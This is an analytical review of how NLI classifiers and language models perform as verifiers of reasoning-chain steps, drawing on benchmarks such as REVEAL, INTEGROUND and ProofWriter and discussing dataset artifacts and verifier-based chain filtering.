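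Jacovi and colleagues don't label logic steps that come after a bad inference, because they treat the correctness of those steps as undefined. REVEAL therefore can't be used to test how a checker handles errors that carry over from one inference to the next.

The models that wrote the chains had more trouble with facts than with logic. In 77.3% of the chains, at least one step lacks full support from the passages, while only 18.5% contain a logically incorrect step. However, Jacovi's team looked at 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. In most of these cases the passage was relevant but the reader needed extra knowledge, such as that "ACM" stands for the Association for Computing Machinery. In others the search had found the wrong passage. *GRACE* (2026), a newer benchmark, makes the same criticism of REVEAL and avoids the problem by giving models the documents before they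 reason.

### One classifier on two tasks

The classifier is a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the large version of RoBERTa. It comes from TRUE, a project by Honovich and colleagues on checking whether a text agrees with its source. It was trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, as well as SciTail, which is built from science questions, and VitaminC, another fact-checking dataset. Because T5 generates text, the classifier writes "1" if the premise supports the hypothesis and "0" if not, instead of having a separate output for each of the three NLI labels. Its score is the probability of "1".

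Jacovi and colleagues compared it with four language models, each prompted with up to eight worked examples. The figures are macro-F1:

| Checker | Does the passage support the step? | Does the step follow from earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| Always the more common label | 43 | 44 |

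The last row follows from the class balance. Jacovi's team reports 80 correct steps for every 20 incorrect ones in the logic test, so a checker that always answered "correct" would have an F1 of 89 on the correct steps and 0 on the incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 44. The T5 classifier scores only three points higher.

The classifier also loses its lead on facts when the task has separate labels for contradicted steps and steps that merely lack support. It scored 55.0 on this version, while PaLM-2-L scored 70.7. This is unsurprising, because a single score for support doesn't directly separate the two kinds of step.

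### Too strict and too lenient

The classifier and most of the prompted models make opposite mistakes on logic. Jacovi and colleagues report an F1 for each class, from which we can estimate how many steps each checker labeled correctly. If a checker labels h steps of a class correctly and makes E errors in total, its F1 for that class is 2h / (2h + E). E is the same for both classes, and adding it to the two values of h gives the total number of steps.

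For the T5 classifier, the F1 is 0.576 on correct steps and 0.371 on incorrect ones. Out of 100 steps, it therefore rightly passed about 34, rightly rejected about 15 and got 51 wrong. At the stated class balance, the errors divide as follows:

| Checker | Invalid steps caught, of 20 | Valid steps rejected, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier | 15 | 46 |
| PaLM-2-L | 14 | 9 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 7 | 4 |
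| Flan-UL2-20B | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 8 |

The rows for the language models are approximate, because each averages the results of five prompts.

The classifier caught about as many invalid steps as PaLM-2-L and three times as many as GPT-3, but it also rejected more than half of the valid steps. A checker that rejected the same number of steps at random would have caught 12 of the 20 invalid steps. GPT-3 and the two Flan models let most invalid steps through. Jacovi's team describe all the prompted models as biased towards "correct", but that description fits PaLM-2-L poorly, since its errors are split fairly evenly between accepting invalid steps and rejecting valid ones.

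Whether the 15 is a good result depends on the share of logic steps that are valid, and the published figures for that share disagree. The results give 80%, the text gives 87.5%, and the counts (1,070 of 1,390) give 77%, perhaps because they include steps with an undefined label. The 87.5% can't describe the steps that the classifier was tested on, because it would leave fewer invalid steps than the classifier caught. The classifier would be barely better than random rejection if 77% of the steps were valid, but it would have caught practically every invalid step if 85% were. On any of these figures, it misclassified about half the steps, mostly by rejecting valid ones.

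### Why the classifier rejected valid steps

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims does not carry over to complex logical structures. The part about simple factual claims is convincing. FEVER and VitaminC train a classifier to compare a claim with a piece of evidence, which is almost exactly REVEAL's attribution task. Nothing in the training mixture closely resembles a chain of reasoning.

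It is less clear that complexity is the problem. REVEAL's chains average 3.4 steps, and many inferences are as simple as seeing that 39.53 is more than 39.24. Several other features of the test could make a classifier reject such steps.

The most important problem may be that the premise left out the question. Jacovi and colleagues define the task as judging a step against the question and the previous steps, but their prompt contains only the previous steps. If the classifier got the same premise, it could not have verified many valid steps. For example, the printed chain about the black widow ends with "So the answer is yes." No set of facts about spiders and peaches entails that sentence without the question, so a strict classifier should label it neutral.

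Such steps are common because each of the 1,002 chains ends with a step that gives the answer, and the benchmark has only 1,390 logic steps in total. Some of these final steps will have an undefined label or bring in new facts, but the rest could still make up well over half of the test. The language models faced the same gap, but they could learn from their worked examples that a sentence like this is normally correct, while the classifier had no such examples.

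The annotators also applied a looser standard than entailment. They judged whether the inference in a step was "consistent with the previous steps", although the answer options referred to correct and incorrect inferences. The team also expected them to use background knowledge. In one sample chain, the premises are that Taco Bell has thousands of locations and Roy Rogers fewer than 500, and the conclusion is that more people go in and out of Taco Bell each year. Jacovi and colleagues class this chain as correct, as most readers would, but the conclusion needs the further premise that the average Roy Rogers isn't many times busier than the average Taco Bell. Researchers have since compared RoBERTa and larger models on premises with gaps of this kind.

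Arithmetic probably explains some of the rejections too. A quarter of the questions come from Fermi, where a typical step multiplies an average income of $63,051 by 123 million workers. A classifier trained on captions, Wikipedia claims and school science has little basis for checking the product.

The effect of the cutoff is harder to assess, because Jacovi and colleagues don't report what score, on the classifier's scale of 0 to 1, a step needed to pass. A lower cutoff would have passed more of the valid steps but also more of the invalid ones, and we can't tell whether macro-F1 would have risen without the scores themselves. For the attribution task, the choice hardly matters. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested the same classifier on REVEAL's attribution labels and found a balanced accuracy of 87.2% with a cutoff of 0.5 and 87.6% with a cutoff tuned on other REVEAL data. (Balanced accuracy is the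 average of the share of supported steps that a checker passes and the share of unsupported steps that it rejects.) It also notes that most fact-checking models give scores close to 0 or 1, so a small change of cutoff probably wouldn't have improved the logic result much either.

The classifier may find logic steps harder because they require combining sentences. A logic step typically draws on two earlier steps at once, while a passage often supports a claim in one place. *MiniCheck* argues that existing fact-checking models are weak at this kind of synthesis. Premise length is an unlikely cause, since the classifier did well with the Wikipedia passages, which average 103 words, and the earlier steps of a chain usually come to only two or three short sentences.

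Jacovi and colleagues did not try a better test of these explanations, which would be to add the question to the premise and rewrite each final step as a full statement, such as "A black widow would have use for peaches." If the classifier still rejected half the valid steps, their explanation would look much stronger.

Based on this result, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) suggest in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that ready-made NLI classifiers may not be usable for judging validity at all. They name ROSCOE and ReCEval as work that assumed otherwise. The result is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion because it comes from one classifier that may not have been given the question. But the weak results of ROSCOE and ReCEval on model-written chains also support the conclusion.

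### How far the annotators agreed

Jacovi and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if they always agree and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. These values are low for a benchmark, especially one whose annotators went through three pilot rounds.

To deal with this, the team set aside every chain with a step on which fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label. That removed 18% of the chains, so all the scores above come from the clearer cases. A checker used on ordinary chains would also be run on disputed ones, which may have no right verdict. Of the 52 disputed logic steps, 42% involved a calculation or unit conversion that was hard to verify, 31% involved an unclear reference or standard, and 29% came after an invalid inference, which some annotators may have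 found hard to separate from the step they were labeling.

Noisy labels lower the highest score any checker can reach, but they don't explain the gap between the classifier's two results, because annotator agreement was almost the same for both tasks. PaLM-2-L's score of 77.6 also shows that the logic labels are regular enough for a model to predict many of them.

### From single steps to whole chains

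The classifier's results suggest using an NLI classifier to check the facts and a language model to check the logic. This requires knowing which steps state facts and which draw inferences. In Jacovi's experiments, annotators had labelled the steps by type. When the language models had to classify the steps instead, the best, PaLM-2-L, had a macro-F1 of only 64.1.

Even so, checking step by step was clearly better than judging a chain as a whole. REVEAL compared each language model's single verdict on the entire chain with a verdict assembled from its judgments of the individual steps, including its own guesses about their type. Checking step by step raised macro-F1 from 61.9 to 76.4 for PaLM-2-L and from 35.6 to 71.9 for GPT-3, mostly by catching more of the faulty chains. The comparison did not include the T5 classifier.

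### Scores since 2024

Later work has used REVEAL almost entirely as a test of fact-checking. *MiniCheck* included it in LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets that has since become a public leaderboard, but took only the attribution labels. On these, progress has been slow because there was little room for it:

| Checker | Year | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier | 2024 | 87.2 |
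| GPT-4 | 2024 | 87.8 |
| MiniCheck's RoBERTa classifier | 2024 | 88.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 89.0 |
| GauntletScore's engine | 2026 | 90.6 |

The last two figures come from *GauntletScore* (November 2026). Nimble-v4-max has 27 billion parameters, while MiniCheck's RoBERTa has 355 million and is almost as accurate.

Macro-F1 figures from January 2026 show a similar pattern. Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on REVEAL*, a page that collects published results, lists GPT-5 at 93.7, GPT-4.1 at 93.2 and o3 at 92.2. AlignScore-large, another RoBERTa classifier with 355 million parameters, also scores 92.2. A small classifier is therefore still nearly as good as a far larger model at deciding whether a short passage supports a short claim. Saying what is wrong with an unsupported claim is harder, and *InFi-Check* (2026) finds that even GPT-5 has difficulty identifying specific types of error.

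The T5 classifier did worse on other fact-checking datasets than on REVEAL. Its average over the ten datasets in LLM-AggreFact was 61.0, the lowest of all the systems that *MiniCheck* tested, and its best result outside REVEAL was 69.0. REVEAL's claims average 11 words and its passages are short, so they resemble FEVER much more than the meeting transcripts and long web pages in some of the other datasets.

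The logic labels have no such series of results. The 2024 scores appear to be the latest published, so PaLM-2-L, a model several generations old, still has the best score on record. Current language models would very probably do better. An NLI classifier might also do better if given the question and a suitable cutoff, but this has not been tested on REVEAL.

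## RoBERTa and larger models on premises of several sentences

Jacovi and colleagues blamed complex logic when their classifier rejected valid steps in REVEAL, but gaps in the premises could also explain the rejections. Sanyal and colleagues tested a RoBERTa classifier on a wider range of premises, most of them several sentences long. It did well on standard NLI data and on science arguments that state every premise, but poorly where the premises omit information that the reader must supply.

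### Ten datasets, 100 pairs each

The classifier is the RoBERTa-large that Nie and colleagues trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI. Sanyal's team drew 100 pairs from each of ten datasets and gave the same pairs to GPT-4 and to crowdworkers, three per pair. The first three datasets in the table are NLI data. The next five are reading tests, where a program turned each question and answer option into a statement, and only the correct option counts as supported by the passage. In the last two, the premise is an explanation of the hypothesis. The figures are macro-F1:

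| Dataset | Premise | RoBERTa | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNLI | Short texts | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| FEVER | Wikipedia sentences | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ANLI | Short passages | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| CosmosQA | Everyday stories | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| DREAM | Dialogues | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| BoolQ | Passages for yes/no questions | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
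| RACE | School exam passages | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Entailer | Science facts | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| ECQA | Explanations of everyday facts | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average | | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

RoBERTa had an advantage on FEVER and ANLI because it had trained on other pairs from both datasets. But it also slightly outscored GPT-4 on WaNLI, which it had not trained on.

On RACE, RoBERTa did no better than a checker that always answers "not support", which gets a macro-F1 of 0.43 because three of the four options are wrong. The RACE sample may have been unusually hard, since GPT-4 scored 0.68 on it but 0.85 on the full test set.

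The labels in the reading tests also put a strict classifier at a disadvantage. In one SocialIQA item, Alex tells campers a very scary ghost story, and the correct answer is that Skylar will want to run screaming. The story makes this more likely than the other options, such as that Skylar will want to cry, but doesn't entail it. A classifier that labels all the options neutral therefore fails the test, even though it is arguably right about entailment.

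### Why the two explanation datasets differ

RoBERTa's 0.87 on Entailer and 0.37 on ECQA look like success and total failure. Much of the gap comes from the metric, because every ECQA pair has the label "support". If a checker accepts a share r of the pairs, its precision on that class is 1 and its recall is r. Its F1 on the class is therefore 2r / (1 + r). The other class has no members, so a single rejection makes its F1 zero, and the average becomes:

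macro-F1 = r / (1 + r)

A checker that accepts 99 of the 100 pairs scores only 0.50. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers each scored 0.48, which means they each accepted about 92 pairs. RoBERTa scored 0.37, so it accepted about 59 and rejected about 41 explanations that people had written to justify a correct answer, about five times as many as GPT-4 rejected. This is a poor result, but far from a total failure. The crowdworkers' task was more lenient than the classifier's because they could also choose "partially support", which Sanyal's team counted as support.

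The rest of the difference comes from how the premises were written. ECQA's explanations are for everyday questions, and people rarely state the obvious when explaining everyday matters. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) combines the science steps of EntailmentBank with new steps. EntailmentBank contains only good steps, so a model wrote arguments for wrong answers to the same questions, and crowdworkers judged separately whether each premise was true and whether the conclusion followed. Most of the steps in *Entailer* have only two or three short premises, which combine directly into the conclusion.

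One argument for a wrong answer was that a rabbit has six legs, because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The step is valid, though its second premise is false. GPT-4 may have lost points on pairs like this. In one pair, the premises are that an iron oxide can be made from oxygen and rust, and that oxygen and rust are both gases at room temperature. GPT-4 rejected the conclusion that an iron oxide can be made from two elements that are gases at room temperature. It may have done this because rust is not a gas, especially as it had been asked whether the hypothesis was "correct".

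Tafjord and colleagues built the dataset to train a question-answering system, also called Entailer, that judges truth and validity separately. For each possible answer, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters writes premises, scores how likely each one is to be true, and scores the inference from them. The argument's score is the product of these scores. If the two rabbit premises got 0.99 and 0.02 and the inference got 0.97, the argument would score about 0.02. The system chooses the answer with the highest-scoring argument, so the argument determines the answer, but the reasons for the scores remain hidden inside T5. Tafjord's team also tried a version in which T5's direct answer could overrule the best argument. On one set of science questions, that version's final answer differed from the best-argued one 16.8% of the time.

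### A step with an unstated premise

Suppose a chain contains this step: "The northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of Earth. If a place is in summer, it has the most sunlight. So the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer." The step omits the premise that a hemisphere of Earth is a place. If a classifier gives the step 0.35 for entailment, 0.63 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction, it fails an entailment threshold of 0.5.

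Rejecting the step is correct if the conclusion must follow from the stated premises alone. But by the looser standard of NLI, the conclusion does follow, because no reader doubts that a hemisphere is a place, and the rejection is a false alarm. The score is the same under both readings, so we can't tell from it which one is right.

The user can add the missing premise and run the classifier again. If the entailment probability rises to 0.95, the gap was the only problem. But someone still has to decide whether the added premise is true. Tafjord and colleagues found that Entailer mistakenly argued that seeds are often found inside a strawberry because seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit. This argument needs the unstated premise that strawberries are like most fruits in this respect, which is false because their seeds are on the outside. A checker lenient enough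 to pass the hemisphere step would probably pass the strawberry step too.

Gaps like these are common. Graduate students sorted 400 of Sanyal's pairs, from ANLI, CosmosQA, SocialIQA and Entailer, by the reasoning they require. In about 30%, the premise lacked a general fact or a piece of common sense, and in another 25% it lacked a detail specific to the situation. Readers can supply the general knowledge themselves, but they would have to guess the specific details.

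RoBERTa models trained on ANLI have seen such pairs, since many pairs in ANLI depend on outside knowledge. Williams and colleagues measured the average probability that a RoBERTa-large trained partly on ANLI gave to the correct label. It was 0.70 for first-round pairs that need outside reasoning, close to the 0.73 for pairs that depend on basic matters such as negation or comparison. However, the correct label for over half of the first group is neutral, so the 0.70 reflects the ability to notice missing information at least as much as the ability to supply it.

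### What happens when evidence is missing

Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *INTEGROUND* by removing premises. They took 1,625 statements, each supported by several pieces of evidence together, from EntailmentBank, WiCE (a set of Wikipedia claims), and HotpotQA and MuSiQue (two sets of questions that require combining facts). They presented each statement with all its evidence, with all its evidence plus irrelevant facts, with only part of its evidence, and with a mostly irrelevant selection of facts. A checker should accept the statement in the first two cases and reject it in the other two.

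These are the percentages of correct verdicts on the EntailmentBank statements:

| Checker | Complete | Irrelevant facts added | Incomplete | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa xlarge | 87.1 | 87.1 | 79.4 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 97.1 | 34.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4 | 97.9 | 26.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7 | 99.4 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 84.1 | 67.9 | 88.8 |

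GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 66% to 83% of the incomplete sets and 46% to 60% of the uninformative ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet accepted the hemisphere statement even when given only three facts about daylight and sunshine, with no mention of hemispheres or summer. DeBERTa accepted the statement with all its evidence and rejected it when given only the fact that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of Earth.

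The results for incomplete evidence probably overstate the models' fault. Cheng's team removed premises at random, so some of the "incomplete" sets must lack only a trivial fact, such as that a hemisphere is a place. Most readers would accept those sets as sufficient. The errors on uninformative evidence are harder to excuse, and GPT-4o made them almost half the time.

The models were much better at rejecting incomplete evidence from the other sources, where GPT-4o was right in 75% to 85% of cases. EntailmentBank's statements are school science that a language model has already learned, whereas it may not have learned who managed a hotel in a particular film. If this explains the difference, an LLM judge is least reliable at checking validity when the conclusion is a well-known fact.

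DeBERTa's weakness is that it rejects too much. The table gives precision and recall on complete evidence, in percent:

| Source | DeBERTa precision | DeBERTa recall | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 84.3 | 87.1 | 63.6 | 97.2 |
| WiCE | 96.5 | 53.3 | 88.1 | 66.0 |
| HotpotQA | 91.5 | 80.7 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| MuSiQue | 88.5 | 48.7 | 82.9 | 49.8 |

DeBERTa is more precise on all four sources, but it rejects complete evidence about half the time on WiCE and MuSiQue. Long premises may be part of the reason on MuSiQue, where each piece of evidence is a paragraph, and GPT-4o does no better there. Length can't explain the result on WiCE, where a piece of evidence averages 22 tokens. Some WiCE statements may depend on context that the evidence leaves out.

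The contrast between small classifiers and language models varies with the model and the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as strict as DeBERTa, and all of these models date from 2024 or earlier. When Cheng's team told GPT-4o to check whether the evidence was complete, it correctly rejected 62.9% of the incomplete EntailmentBank sets, up from 34.4%, but its acceptance of complete sets fell from 97.4% to 88.2%.

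Cheng and colleagues also combined the two kinds of checker by putting the NLI model's prediction in the language model's prompt. The language models then rejected more incomplete and uninformative evidence, but they also rejected more complete evidence. The combination therefore suits users who are willing to recheck some valid steps to miss fewer bad ones.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A classifier can also get the right label for the wrong reason. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to predict labels from hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test pairs and about 53% of MNLI's, while always guessing the most common label would get about 35%. This was possible because crowdworkers had written the hypotheses in predictable ways. To contradict a caption, they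 often added "not" or "nobody", or described people as sleeping. For a neutral hypothesis they added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall", and for an entailment they used a more general word, such as "animal" instead of "dog".

Another shortcut is word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers accept a hypothesis if all its words appear in the premise. In MNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support this rule and 261 contradict it. McCoy and colleagues wrote test pairs on which the rule fails, such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, trained on MNLI, got none of the pairs right in which the hypothesis only swaps the premise's subject and object.

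Word overlap matters more for reasoning steps, because their conclusions usually reuse the words of their premises. This may be one reason ReCEval's classifier had so much trouble with swapped premises and conclusions. McCoy's pairs also include the premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran" with the conclusion "The artist slept". Drawing that conclusion means taking the condition of a rule as a fact, a mistake that can also occur in a reasoning chain. BERT detected it only about half the time. Adding examples of this kind to the training data reduced the problem.

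Hypotheses still contain clues to the label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again finds that "not", "nobody" and "never" point to contradiction in SNLI, but giving less weight to training pairs with such clues improved accuracy by only 0.2 points. The clues are stronger when language models write the data. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. BERT could correctly label 86% to 96% of the resulting pairs from the hypothesis alone, compared with 72% for SNLI. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict a caption.

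Whether current classifiers rely on these clues is less certain. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell to 35%, no better than guessing, when the premises were removed. This suggests that RoBERTa doesn't rely on the clues, but a classifier trained on pairs may behave oddly when given only the hypothesis, and a "not" could still sway it when the premise is present. ANLI has weaker clues than SNLI and MNLI, but a high score on it doesn't prove reasoning either. Nie and colleagues found that, on ANLI's last two rounds, a RoBERTa trained only on ANLI scored 43%, while one trained and tested without the premises scored about 42%.

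In the newest work, a classifier learned a shortcut from the premise, a problem that bears directly on detecting missing premises. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained DeBERTa to check scientific claims and varied only the training examples labelled "not enough information". When those examples had a blank marker in place of evidence, DeBERTa learned to recognise the marker and failed on all 54 test cases in which the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient, mostly by calling the claim supported. It caught 22% of these cases when the training examples used unrelated passages instead, and 92% when they were a mixture of five kinds.

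Training can cause the same problem in a language model. Qwen2.5-7B caught 96% of the cases without any training, but only 1% after training on the blank markers. The ready-made classifiers were trained on more varied examples, and Cheng's results show that DeBERTa can detect missing evidence. But training data for a new step checker should include steps that lack just one necessary premise.

### Training a verifier and filtering chains

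Sanyal's team tried to improve on RoBERTa by fine-tuning Flan-T5-xxl, the 11-billion-parameter model that also wrote the chains in ReCEval's sampling experiment. The prompt gives the premise p and the hypothesis h, and asks whether the hypothesis is correct. The score compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s(p, h) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The team trained one version by classification, which pushes the score towards 1 for supported hypotheses and towards 0 for the others. They trained another by ranking. It sees a premise with two hypotheses, h and a weaker one h′, and learns to score h higher by at least a margin m:

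loss = max(0, s(p, h′) − s(p, h) + m)

If h scores 0.8, h′ scores 0.6 and the margin is 0.3, the loss is 0.1. The loss is zero once the gap reaches 0.3. The published formula swaps the two scores, which would train the model to score the weaker hypothesis higher, so it is presumably a misprint. Some weaker hypotheses were the wrong options in reading tests. Others were generated by GPT-3.5, with instructions to avoid words such as "not" and "never", which should keep out the best-known clue.

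On the full test sets, the ranking version averaged 0.78 and the classification version 0.77, compared with 0.71 for Flan-T5 before fine-tuning and 0.79 for GPT-4. Ranking averaged higher than classification only because of CosmosQA, where it scored 0.83 and classification scored 0.66. Ranking helps when the right answer is merely the best of several, as in the ghost story. On the three NLI datasets, ranking did slightly worse than classification.

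The team then used the verifier to choose among chains. A language model writes 40 chains for a multiple-choice question. For each, the verifier takes the whole chain as the premise and the question with the chain's answer as the hypothesis. The five chains with the highest scores vote on the answer, and the other 35 are dropped. Unlike ReCEval's sampling experiment, this one has the natural baseline, a vote among all 40. The figures are average accuracy, in percent, on CommonsenseQA and two sets of science questions:

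| Model that wrote the chains | Vote of all 40 | Filter with original Flan-T5 | Filter with ranking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 58.6 | 64.2 | 67.0 |
| Codex-001 | 59.6 | 64.4 | 68.7 |
| LaMDA-137B | 67.2 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| ChatGPT | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

The ranking version adds 6 to 7 points on average, but only 1.7 for ChatGPT, the strongest of the four models that wrote the chains. Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to weaker models writing more chains that don't support their answers. In one discarded chain, for example, the model writes that the digestive system breaks down food to provide energy, and then answers "excretory".

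The gain is good evidence that the verifier's ranking helps to pick answers, but little evidence that the verifier can find invalid steps, because it never checks steps individually. If the last sentence of a chain states the answer, the chain entails that answer however bad the earlier steps are. The filter doesn't check facts either. It kept a chain containing the false claim that the circulatory system breaks down food, because the answer "circulatory" follows from the chain.

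The verifier may also have learned many of the answers in training. Its training data included ECQA, which contains explanations for CommonsenseQA questions, so it could score a correct answer highly whatever the chain says. That would also explain why the weakest chain generators gained so much more than ChatGPT. Having the verifier rank the answers with the chains removed would test this, but Sanyal's team doesn't report such a test. They also didn't try the RoBERTa classifier as a filter, so the gain isn't evidence that a small NLI model would produce a similar one.

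## DeBERTa and logic solvers on deductive steps

RoBERTa struggled most when a premise was missing, so an entailment classifier might do better on logic puzzles, where the text states everything the answer needs. Sadeddine and Suchanek tested this with DeBERTa. It accepted most valid steps about school science, but rejected nearly three quarters of the valid steps in some of the simplest puzzles. On one set of chains, using DeBERTa only to match phrases and a solver to do the logic halved the number of invalid steps accepted. Checkers that translate whole steps into formal logic do very well on simple sentences, but often fail on ordinary prose.

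### Two labels for every step

The benchmark has 1,409 chains with 5,194 steps, taken from ProofWriter, ProntoQA, FOLIO and EntailmentBank. Programs generated the puzzles in ProofWriter, which uses short sentences about people and animals, and in ProntoQA, which uses invented words ("Every zumpus is a numpus"). People wrote the FOLIO puzzles, which cover real-life subjects in more varied language.

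ProofWriter and EntailmentBank come with correct reasoning chains, so the two researchers introduced errors by negating a sentence, replacing one with an irrelevant sentence or, in ProofWriter only, deleting a premise. These chains supply 59% of the steps. Three language models wrote the rest, for ProntoQA and FOLIO. The researchers labelled each step for validity and groundedness, and agreed on 98.6% of the labels.

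The *Legend of Zelda* chain shows why a step needs both labels. The first step, which concludes that the critics acclaimed the game, is grounded but invalid. The second is valid but not grounded, because it relies on the invented rule about acclaimed games. A checker that tested only one property would miss one of the two errors.

A step counted as valid if DeBERTa classified its premises together as entailing the conclusion, as in ReCEval. It counted as grounded if DeBERTa classified each premise as entailed by a single earlier sentence or, in a variant called Full Context, by the whole puzzle and all earlier conclusions joined into one text.

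### Which steps DeBERTa passes

The number of invalid steps a checker lets through can be calculated from its published precision and recall for valid steps and the share of valid steps in each dataset. Of every 100 steps in the negated EntailmentBank chains, 47 are valid and 53 are invalid. DeBERTa's recall is 0.87, so it passes about 41 of the valid steps. Its precision is 0.77, so it passes about 53 steps in total, including about 12 invalid ones, or 23% of all invalid steps.

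The table gives these rates, as approximate percentages, for DeBERTa and for LLaMa3-8B, a small language model that the researchers prompted with ten NLI examples.

| Steps | DeBERTa: valid passed | DeBERTa: invalid passed | LLaMa3-8B: valid passed | LLaMa3-8B: invalid passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, sentence negated | 26 | 4 | 88 | 5 |
| ProofWriter, premise deleted | 26 | 13 | 87 | 24 |
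| ProofWriter, irrelevant sentence | 29 | 16 | 88 | 27 |
| ProntoQA, written by models | 41 | 27 | 95 | 68 |
| FOLIO, written by models | 63 | 32 | 91 | 66 |
| EntailmentBank, sentence negated | 87 | 23 | 99 | 43 |
| EntailmentBank, irrelevant sentence | 87 | 33 | 98 | 71 |

DeBERTa's low pass rate on ProofWriter is surprising because the logic is simple. In a typical step, the premises are that all cold, quiet things are smart and that Charlie is cold and quiet, and the conclusion is that Charlie is smart. LLaMa3-8B passes nearly nine in ten valid steps of this kind.

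Difficult logic can't explain the gap between ProofWriter and EntailmentBank. In one EntailmentBank step, the premises are that hunting an animal can make it extinct and that a sloth is an animal, and the conclusion is that hunting sloths can make them extinct. Like the step about Charlie, it applies a general rule to a particular case. But the conclusion about sloths is plausible in the real world, while nothing outside the puzzle connects being cold and quiet with being smart. DeBERTa may therefore rely heavily on whether a conclusion is plausible. Replacing the nouns in EntailmentBank with invented words would test this, but the two researchers didn't try it.

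Plausibility would also explain why some invalid steps pass. In one FOLIO chain, the premises are that an animal is either a monkey or a bird and that Rock is not an animal. The conclusion is that Rock is neither a monkey nor a bird. DeBERTa passed this step, but it is invalid because the premises don't include the fact that monkeys and birds are animals. By the looser standard of NLI, DeBERTa was arguably right, since readers know that both are.

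Sadeddine and Suchanek write that direct NLI is too generous. This is true of LLaMa3-8B, which accepts about two thirds of the invalid steps that models wrote. But DeBERTa is too strict on the artificial puzzles, and on FOLIO it often accepts invalid steps and often rejects valid ones.

### DeBERTa is better at checking where premises come from

As in REVEAL, the classifier is much better at matching a statement with its source than at judging an inference. On FOLIO chains written by LLaMa2, its Somers' D is 0.78 for groundedness and 0.41 for validity. On those written by LLaMa3, the values are 0.83 and 0.22.

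String matching, which accepts a premise only if the same sentence appears earlier, is practically perfect on the damaged chains, because their premises are word-for-word copies. Language models often reword premises, and on the same two sets of FOLIO chains string matching gets a D of only 0.58 and 0.61, so the classifier is clearly useful there.

DeBERTa usually does worse when given the full context. Comparing premises with one sentence at a time gives a higher D in seven of nine sets. This count excludes the FOLIO chains by Mixtral, whose published NLI figures are identical to those for a ProofWriter set, probably because of a copying error. The gap is largest for irrelevant sentences in EntailmentBank, where using the full context lowers D from 0.65 to 0.35.

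The clearest exception is negated ProofWriter sentences, where the full context raises D from 0.72 to 1.0. When DeBERTa receives the context one sentence at a time, a single false entailment is enough to pass a premise. The full context always includes the original sentence, which contradicts the negated one.

### LINC translates the step for a theorem prover

LINC has a language model translate the step into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for properties, relations, "all" and "some". A theorem prover, rather than the model, then checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If the translation is right, the verdict is certain. The original LINC used GPT-3.5, but Sadeddine and Suchanek mainly used LLaMa3-8B, which did about as well.

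The next table compares LINC with the other methods on validity. The figures are Somers' D, averaged over the versions of each dataset.

| Checker | ProofWriter | ProntoQA | FOLIO | EntailmentBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| LLaMa3-8B | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| LINC | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| ProntoQA's own parser | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| VANESSA with string matching | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
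| VANESSA with DeBERTa | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| VANESSA with LLaMa3-8B | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

LINC more than doubles LLaMa3-8B's score on ProntoQA, even though LLaMa3-8B still does the translating. Translating the sentences is evidently easier for the model than judging the inference.

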